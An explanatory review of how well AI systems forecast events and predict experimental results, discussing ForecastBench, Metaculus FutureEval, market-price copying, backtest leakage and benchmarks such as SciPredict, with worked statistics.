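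The Forecasting Research Institute changed its verdict in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and a system from Cassi AI then ranked above them on market questions, which no model had done before. The institute thought the market result was more telling, because doing well on dataset questions mostly depends on looking up figures and working out how often something has happened in the past, while market questions often concern one-off events.

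Overall, the institute could not distinguish the superforecasters from Cassi's system (p = 0.41), two entries from xAI (0.16 and 0.15) or one from Google DeepMind (0.14). Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two forecasters were equally accurate. A high value does not show that they are equally accurate, because a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce a p-value of 0.14. The institute says that the error ranges overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

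The human forecasts are also old. The institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024, so the AI systems of 2026 have answered different questions. To compare them with the superforecasters, the institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the calculation from the published data. The superforecasters answered 57 market questions that have since been settled. They scored 0.0830 on these and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative number means better than the market. Cassi's is −0.0220. The 95% range is −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi, so their results are nearly the same.

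Without the adjustment, the comparison would have been unfair to the humans, because their questions were harder than the whole pool, on which the market scored 0.0769. The adjustment is exact only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that this advantage differs, but correcting for the humans' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006.

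Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects to comparing constantly improving machines with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The criticism of using a snapshot is fair. The criticism of how people worked overlooks the discussion stage in the 2024 experiment. However, the superforecasters had only nine days, while Good Judgment's usual practice is to keep revising. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get many attempts. This matters because the best of several hundred entries will usually owe part of its rank to luck.

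The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would settle much of this. It does not appear to have published any results by early December.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has kept its human comparison up to date. Its FutureEval tournaments pit AI forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional forecasters chosen for their record on the site. According to Metaculus, bots in spring 2026 received questions one at a time and had an hour and a half for each. The professionals answered a random third of the same questions, had three days for each, and could discuss them. Bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, but they were free to look up betting prices elsewhere.

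To form a bot team, Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered. Choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky there. On a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

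score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

The score is zero when the bots and the professionals agree and negative when the professionals did better. An average of −20 means that where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With an average of −0.26, the bots would typically have given it 59.8%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
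|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The range in the table is derived from that p-value and includes a modest lead for either side. Metaculus gave a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring, which is about 0.49 when doubled to make it two-sided. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is hard to attribute to chance, since those two ranges don't overlap.

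In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Only a small group of top bots nearly tied with the professionals, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

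These programs build extra steps around a language model. The spring winner, for example, runs several kinds of search in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. To compare the models themselves, Metaculus runs its own bots with one fixed prompt. The best of these, built on GPT-5.1, came only 18th of 173. Metaculus also ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. Reasoning therefore seems to help with forecasts, although it often made models worse at abstaining in the tests of unanswerable questions.

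Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a looser contest with new questions every week. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer season, including first, as of 20 August. He works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring season, and he compares such results to exhibition matches.

Rankings in the Cup can overstate how well bots forecast, because a bot can answer every question while most people answer only a few. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But according to Metaculus, only 54 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those, which is in the lower half.

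### The copying problem

For each question taken from a prediction market, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. If a bet pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents implies a 36% chance of that event. Such prices are good forecasts. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, in which the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, with systematic errors in some important areas. A system that repeats the price will therefore score well without doing any forecasting of its own. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

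The original scoring rule made copying even more attractive. Until a market question was settled, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the crowd's latest forecast. A model that copied the crowd therefore lost almost nothing, while a model that forecast 90% when the crowd's forecast was 36% lost 0.29 points (0.54²), even if the event happened a month later.

A model that copies market prices tracks the world indirectly, as it does when it repeats a memorised fact, because traders would have set a different price if the facts were different. But we can't infer from its score how well it would do on a question that matters only to one company or town, where there is no price to copy.

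Dominus, who writes under a pseudonym, examined 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions to see which forecasters had beaten the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better before any correction for the number of tests. But Dominus estimated that about 90 of the 527 might have had no real difference from the market, and that about two of those would appear to beat it by luck. After a standard correction, no forecaster reliably beat the price.

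Dominus argues that the two uncorrected results still deserve attention because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. This is a good defence for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues chose as the human standard in 2024, but a poor one for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute picked out Cassi's system because it ranked so high on market questions, and Dominus then tested it on largely the same questions.

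The 527 tests behind the headline result use the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters saw. Across 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A forecaster who copied the number in the prompt would have scored 0.0076 worse on average than the newer price, and could have ended up among the 442. The institute defends using the newer price on the grounds that these systems can find it by searching the web.

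The result is less stark but still poor when measured against the older price. The leaderboard converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √score), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Dominus estimates that copying the price from the prompt earns 70.93, and 204 of the 273 published entries scored that or less. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. These figures apply only to August 2026. The superforecasters' index had been 80.3 in April, and it fell, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market did worse on the questions settled since.

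### Measuring what a forecast adds

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, propose that benchmarks measure a system's advantage over the human crowd. A tester can then hand the price to every system, since copying it earns nothing. For a price *p*, a forecast *f* and an outcome *o* coded 1 or 0, the gain on one question is the price's squared error minus the forecast's:

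gain = (*p* − *o*)² − (*f* − *o*)².

A copier gets exactly zero. If the event has a true chance *q*, the expected gain is

(*p* − *q*)² − (*f* − *q*)²,

so leaving the price pays only when the forecast ends up closer to the true chance than the price was. Suppose the price is 60% and the true chance 70%. A forecaster who says 70% gains 0.01 on average. One who says 85% has moved in the right direction but too far, and loses 0.0125.

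These gains are tiny compared with the effect of luck. The forecaster who says 70% gains 0.07 when the event happens and loses 0.13 when it doesn't, so the standard deviation on a single question is about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 questions for the average gain to reach two standard errors above zero, even though this forecaster corrects a ten-point market error every time. The superforecasters' 57 questions are far fewer than that. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%, which usually leaves little to correct and makes a gain even harder to detect. Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market where it is least certain, so it would help to report the gain on those questions separately.

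A forecast can also be less accurate than the price and still contain information the price lacks. In the example, averaging the 85% forecast and the price, with weights of 40% and 60%, gives exactly 70%. A tester can look for such information by choosing the best weights on one set of questions and checking on another set whether the weighted average is more accurate than the price alone. This is a fairer test of a model that hasn't seen the price.

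Running the same model with and without the price shows how much the model relies on it. ForecastBench does this with its own models. By Dominus's count, models without the price typically scored 51.5 on the index, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the 70.93 for copying it, so on balance the models' changes to the price made the forecasts worse.

Evidence that anyone beats market prices tends to come from interested parties. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prices on the eve of the election. These scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, though a Republican win would have widened the gap. Sixteen races are a small sample, and races on the same night tend to swing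 in the same direction.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander repeats a startup founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the account, and it may well be true, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell a blogger. A trader can also make money without beating the market on a fixed list of questions, by betting only where a price looks wrong.

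The Financial Times compared forecasts of the US central bank's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's summary of the results, the AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasons show that this was because it relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market's estimate was in the low 90s, and the AI system's estimate dipped below 90% before rising.

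### Leakage when researchers reuse past questions

Waiting for events takes months, so researchers often ask a model to forecast questions that are already settled, as if from an earlier date. They call this backtesting. It works only if no information from after that date reaches the model, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways it leaks in.

Many forecasting systems search the web, which can reveal the outcomes they are meant to predict. Testers limit the results to pages published before the forecast date, but site owners update pages without changing the date on them. A search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to before October 2024, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Filtering out such pages does not fully solve the problem, because the search engine ranks old pages using what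 people care about now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, they got articles on how the US elects its president. Few people would have connected January 6 with that subject before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed in October the possibility of a November meeting. They suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

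Leakage can occur even without a document that reveals the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher put the question to a model in 2025 as part of a set of settled questions. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not have been settled yet. A model that infers when the test is taking place can therefore deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found such giveaways in at least 3.8% of one well-known dataset and at least 10% of another. Testers can avoid them by keeping only questions that could have been settled by the time of the test whichever way they turned out.

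Some researchers have language models write questions from old news reports, but these questions can give away their answers because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless it had happened or the question writer had altered a detail of a real case. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers got over 80% right by picking up on such cues.

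Live tests such as ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid all of this leakage, but, like backtests, they use a skewed selection of questions. About half of the Polymarket questions in ForecastBench's original bank were about sport, and many Manifold questions are personal, such as whether the author will go to the gym that day. ForecastBench draws equally from its nine sources, so ACLED's conflict figures supply only about a ninth of each question set. Paleka and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they complain that security and defence make up more than half of the bank, nearly all of it from ACLED. Their objection that the dataset questions follow only a few templates is stronger.

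Many outcomes also depend on the same few events. For example, the answers to a set of questions asked in September 2024 about US policy in 2025 depended heavily on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would have hedged, but one who treated a particular candidate's victory as certain had about an even chance of scoring very well. With enough entrants, a forecaster who gambles this way will probably finish first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since the same gambler is unlikely to win them all.

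### How accuracy varies by subject

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, compared subjects directly. They took questions from three forecasting sites that had been settled between January and July 2025, removed trivial ones, and put 25 on each of six subjects to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered once without any search and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was posted. Averaging the four models' accuracy gives these figures:

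| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

With only 25 questions on each subject, a ten-point difference could easily be chance. The gap between geopolitics and finance is probably real, but it may not reflect better knowledge of geopolitics. Most questions on forecasting sites resolve "no", including 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring FutureEval tournament. If dramatic questions about wars and treaties resolve "no" even more often, a model could score 85% by always predicting "no". Karkar and Chopra don't report what that strategy would score on their questions.

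The models' Brier scores would normally help, but some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 has 88% accuracy on geopolitics and a Brier score of 0.40. A forecast on the correct side of 50% scores at most 0.25 and one on the wrong side at most 1, so the highest possible Brier score at that accuracy is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The model probably gave its confidence in "no" on some questions, and the formula used it as the probability of "yes".

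Individual cases show how news can mislead a model. One model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. It correctly said no without the news, but said yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. The model was also asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, it correctly took MATS for an academic programme that usually opens applications then. When given news snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it changed both its interpretation and its answer.

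AI progress seems to be hard for everyone to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions, that year. AI did solve one. A single surprise proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander's main evidence is that the forecasters underestimated AI progress every year.

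### Conditional and causal forecasts

Alexander thinks AI systems already forecast ordinary questions as well as the best humans or better. That is a little too confident given FutureEval's wide error range, but he is right that the open question is how far the skill extends to unusual kinds of forecast. The most useful of these is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, a minister would rather know how crime will change if she cuts the police budget than how it will change overall.

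About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They are preparing a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

ForecastBench gave an early sign of the weakness. Half of its original 1,000 questions paired two events, A and B, and asked for the probability of each combination: both, only A, only B, or neither. GPT-4o was the best model on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.130 (lower is better). Karger and colleagues had not asked people these questions, so they multiplied the superforecasters' separate probabilities as if the two events were unrelated. This crude method still did better than GPT-4o, scoring 0.076.

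Pairs also have the practical advantage that a tester can score every forecast, because one of the four combinations always occurs. A tester can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true, so if the conditions in a set of 200 questions each have a 25% chance, about 150 forecasts will go unscored. The conditional probability can still be calculated from the answers about the pair, as P(B if A) = P(A and B)/P(A). To check the model's consistency, a tester can compare this figure with the model's direct answer without waiting for any outcome.

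Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Alexander's example is a forecast made in 2025 that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. This could be true because Democratic policies harm the economy, or because a bad economy under a Republican president helps the Democrats win and then continues. A voter wants to know whether the first explanation is true, but no later event will show which one is right, since the election happens only once.

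The institute's solution is to use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which players build up rival societies over many turns. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point as often as they like to see how much difference the change makes. They can then compare the result with what a model predicted. Unlike in the real world, they can change a fact directly and see whether the model's answer changes with it. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he sees no obvious reason why the step from ordinary to causal forecasts should be larger in one than in the other.

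## Predicting the results of experiments

With enough volunteers, an experiment can measure the effect of a leaflet, whereas nobody can find out what a different election result would have done to the economy. The experimenter randomly splits the volunteers into a treatment group, which gets the leaflet, and a control group, which doesn't, then compares their answers afterwards. The groups differ only by chance and by the leaflet, so a gap too large for chance is the leaflet's effect. A model that predicts such effects before anyone has published them can't be repeating the results, and there is usually no market price for it to copy either.

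To run the test, a researcher picks an experiment whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. She describes what the experimenters did and measured, leaves out what they found, and records the model's prediction with web search turned off. She then compares the prediction with the measured result and with predictions from experts who read the same description. She also compares it with a baseline, such as always predicting no effect or the average effect of other treatments, because even these simple rules have small errors in fields where most effects are small.

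### Survey experiments with simulated respondents

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the best-known test of this kind. It uses 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The experimenters preregistered all 70, which means they filed their plans in advance. This makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

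Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants. A prompt describes a person, shows the message that one group saw, and asks how that person would answer the survey question. Other prompts do the same for the control group. The predicted effect is then

average simulated answer with the treatment − average simulated answer without it.

Suppose simulated people rate their willingness to get vaccinated at 62 out of 100 after reading a message and at 57 without it, while real people give 73 and 70. The simulation is off by 11 points with the message and 13 without it. But it predicts an effect of 5 points when the real effect is 3, an error of only 2. Errors that affect both groups equally cancel out when one rating is subtracted from the other, so a poor simulation of public opinion can still give a good prediction of an effect.

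GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results can't explain it. Some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also did well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies, based on an earlier version of the archive with 476 effects.

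The *Nature* article also covers 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, usually against the same outcome. Correlations were lower for these studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. They may be lower partly because treatments in a megastudy resemble each other. Ranking twenty messages about the same vaccine is harder than telling a strong treatment in one experiment from a weak one in another.

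GPT-4 predicted the size of the effects much less accurately. In a commentary on the article, the economist Steve Bickley says GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican participants.

### How a perfect correlation can go with large errors

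A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For predictions *f*ᵢ with average *f̄* and results *y*ᵢ with average *ȳ*, it is

*r* = Σ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²).

Doubling every prediction doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so *r* stays the same. The invented example below shows the effects of five leaflets, in percentage points, and two sets of predictions.

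| Leaflet | Measured effect | Prediction twice too large | Same prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Correlation with results | | 1.00 | undefined |
| Average size of error | | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The doubled predictions correlate perfectly with the actual effects, but their average error is twice that of a rule that predicts 2 points for every leaflet. They do no better than predicting no effect, because a prediction of double the effect and a prediction of zero are both off by the size of the effect.

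A campaign with money for one leaflet should still use the doubled predictions, since they correctly pick out E. An official deciding whether any leaflet is worth the printing costs needs accurate effect sizes, and the doubled predictions would lead them to expect twice the actual benefit. The correlation matters more for tracking, as resolution does in the Brier score. Ranking is also enough for misuse. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among existing ones.

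The error in predictions depends on the task and the model, so users can't correct them all by halving them. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on news headlines in which GPT-4o mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each version. Its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect, and halving them would have reduced that to about 20%.

Mistakes about an effect's size matter to anyone planning a study, because the size determines how many participants are needed. By a standard rule, a study comparing two groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, so an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If a model predicts an effect of 0.2, a researcher following the rule would recruit 400 people per group. If the true effect is 0.1, she needed 1,600, and her chance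 of detecting it with 400 is about 29%.

In *Study planning is better served by Monte Carlo simulation than AI-generated participants*, Cummins (2026) argues that researchers should not use simulated respondents to choose a sample size. Generating 100 times as many answers makes the random error about ten times smaller, but it does not reduce the gap between the model's answers and real people's. He recommends stating a range of plausible effects and simulating the study under each. That is sound advice for sample sizes, but researchers still have to decide which effects are plausible, and a model that has predicted similar experiments well could help.

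Extra training on human data does not necessarily help models predict the size of effects either. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to stand in for participants in real trials. The models could rank participants to some extent, but the treatment effects they produced depended on the differences between groups in the pilot data, which suggests that they had copied those differences. They improved precision only slightly, and no more than conventional statistics did.

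### Forecasting the effect directly

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast the effect itself. She gave them the plans that researchers had filed before their studies, most of which were randomised trials, and compared the forecasts with results that first became public in 2026. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, has a later cutoff, so she could test it only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. She expressed every effect in standard deviations of its outcome to put outcomes such as incomes and exam marks on one scale.

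Part of any forecast's error comes from the experiment. A trial with a limited number of people measures the true effect *τ* with a standard error *SE*, so a forecast *f* has an expected squared error of

(*f* − *τ*)² + *SE*².

Nobody can forecast the second part, so Vivalt also subtracted it for the 538 of the 862 questions where she had the standard errors.

| Forecaster, papers since May 2026 | Mean squared error | With sampling error subtracted |
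|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, though the averaging rule's was also small, at 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% lower than the averaging rule's, or 55% lower after subtracting sampling error. The predicted sizes were also about right. For the three newest models, the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal.

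The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained the result 75–83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, did so 65% of the time. Results with wider ranges were harder to predict, so the stated uncertainty was informative.

Some results may have leaked into the models' training data, because economists present their results in talks and abstracts long before the paper comes out. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded the affected papers. The models recalled some results from the excluded papers and none from the ones she kept. She also removed the papers each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample. The remaining forecasts still beat the averaging rule, which they would not have done if a few leaked papers had produced the advantage.

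The sample may still make the models look better than they are. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions and dropped most of them because the papers reported no clearly matching result that she could put on the common scale. Studies with longer plans also tended to be easier to forecast, and she chose studies with well-documented plans.

### Physics, biology and chemistry

Language models did much worse at predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 405 questions in 33 fields of physics, biology and chemistry, all from papers published after 31 March 2025. Specialists chose the papers, described each experiment and wrote the questions. This work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000. Of the questions, 40% are multiple-choice and 32% require an answer in words, which a judge model marks. The other 28% require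 a number, which counts as right if it falls within a range the specialists set in advance.

Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. A separate group of experts, each answering questions in their own field, got about 20%. Someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions, which have three or four options, and got every other question wrong would score about 10–13% overall, only a little below the weakest models.

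Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and rated how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever the rating, so a user couldn't use either rating to decide which answers to trust. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Since they were right on only about 20% overall, the most feasible group contained at most (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or a fifth, of the questions, assuming no group scored below 5%. Even so, a laboratory could use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip.

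The models did better on the questions that the experts rated as feasible to predict. The questions therefore contained clues to how predictable their answers were, but the models' own ratings did not reflect those clues.

Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models relevant background facts collected by specialists, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Accuracy usually fell when the models wrote their own background first. Yet each model got more than 70% of the specialists' facts right when asked about them separately, and most models did worse when Sehwag and colleagues left those facts out of the background. Part of the failure was that the models did not use relevant information they already had, as with the Wikipedia facts that models had encoded but could not recall.

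### Machine learning experiments

AI developers would like models to predict which experiments are worth running, because training runs are slow and expensive. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using eight small tasks from past programming competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. They started with a working program for each task and had a model propose a change, make it, and train the result. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes this way. For half of them, the researchers prompted the model for a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that the set would include failures as well as successes.

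Five models then predicted the new score from the program, its score, the idea and the changed code. Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by *σ*, the standard deviation of the changes on that task, to make the tasks comparable. After leaving out 19 ideas whose runs or predictions had failed, they fitted a straight line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. *R*² is the share of variation in the predicted changes that this line explains, and the line's slope is how much the predicted change rises when the actual change is 1*σ* larger.

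| Model | *R*² | Slope, predicted on actual | Right direction | Slope, actual on predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes below 1 that every model underestimates the size of changes. The models do underestimate the changes that turned out large, but so would an ideal forecaster with limited information. Results depend partly on chance, and the largest tend to be those where chance added to the idea's own effect. A forecaster who always predicts the true average outcome for such an idea will therefore underestimate the largest results, and her slope will equal her *R*².

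Someone choosing an experiment knows the prediction and wants to estimate the result, so the more useful regression line is the one that estimates the actual change from the predicted change. The slopes of the two lines multiply to *R*², so dividing *R*² by the other line's slope gives this line's slope, shown in the last column of the table. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a change 1*σ* larger, the actual change was on average about 0.8*σ* larger. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were too large, as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments.

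Predictions of direction also need a baseline. By Bansal and colleagues' figures, about 57% of the ideas failed to improve the score, so always predicting a decline would be right at most 57% of the time. Someone who knew only whether the prompt had asked for a better or a worse score, and assumed the idea would work as intended, would be right up to 74% of the time. The predicting models did not have that information. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat this rule, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not.

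An *R*² of 0.49 is still useful for choosing among many ideas. Under a simple statistical model, the idea with the highest prediction beats the average idea by √*R*² times as much as the best idea does, which is 70% as much for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. The three strongest models predicted better with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5's *R*² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest.

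Individual predictions could be badly wrong. GPT-6 Astra had tried to make the dog-breed classifier worse by proposing a stronger constraint on its starting values. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29*σ*, but the score improved by 1.00*σ*. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of these errors may come from noise in training, and the highest achievable *R*² is unknown.

### Why the results differ so much

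Results are easier to predict in some fields than in others. In Vivalt's sample, most treatments had small effects and few made the outcome worse, so a guess of a small positive effect was rarely far off. In chemistry, many results depend on the exact compound and conditions. Sehwag and colleagues' experts were right on 9% of the chemistry questions, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics, and chemistry also tended to be hardest for the models. Predictability can vary as much within a field. Claude Opus 5.5's *R*² was 0.94 on a task about classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds.

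The answer format also has a large effect on scores. When Sehwag and colleagues rewrote their multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell for nearly all the models, although the experiments were the same. Numerical questions were the hardest. A forecast of 0.06 for a measured effect of 0.10 is a small error in Vivalt's scoring, but it would be marked wrong in SciPredict if the accepted range began at 0.08. SciPredict's 20% and a correlation of 0.85 are therefore not comparable measures of how much models know about chemistry and about people.

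BrainBench, an early test by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, used the easiest format, a choice between two options. It had 200 pairs of abstracts from neuroscience papers, each pair containing the original and a version with an altered result (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries*). Luo and colleagues counted the version to which a model gave the higher probability as the model's choice. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for random guessing.

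An abstract reveals more about the result than a description of an experiment does, because its opening sentences were written by people who already knew the result and usually lead up to it. The accuracy of BrainBench's models fell when they saw only the passage with the results. This could be because they had been using the background and methods to predict the result, as Luo and colleagues believe, or because they had simply picked the ending that best suited the introduction. BrainBench's models were also more often right when they were more confident, unlike SciPredict's. The way confidence was measured may partly explain this difference, since BrainBench calculated it from the probabilities of the text, while SciPredict had its models state a number from 1 to 5.

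Earlier publications can give away an answer even when the result is new. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, deciding either as a group of equals or as a leader with advisers. The simulated effects pointed the same way as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Tossing a coin for each comparison would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results also date from 2022, and the experiments concern well-known biases, such as taking more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. A model trained on a psychology textbook could predict the direction of such effects. That is a legitimate way to predict an experiment, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict results that textbooks don't cover or get wrong. To test that ability, a tester can ask experts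 beforehand which results they expect and score the surprising ones separately.

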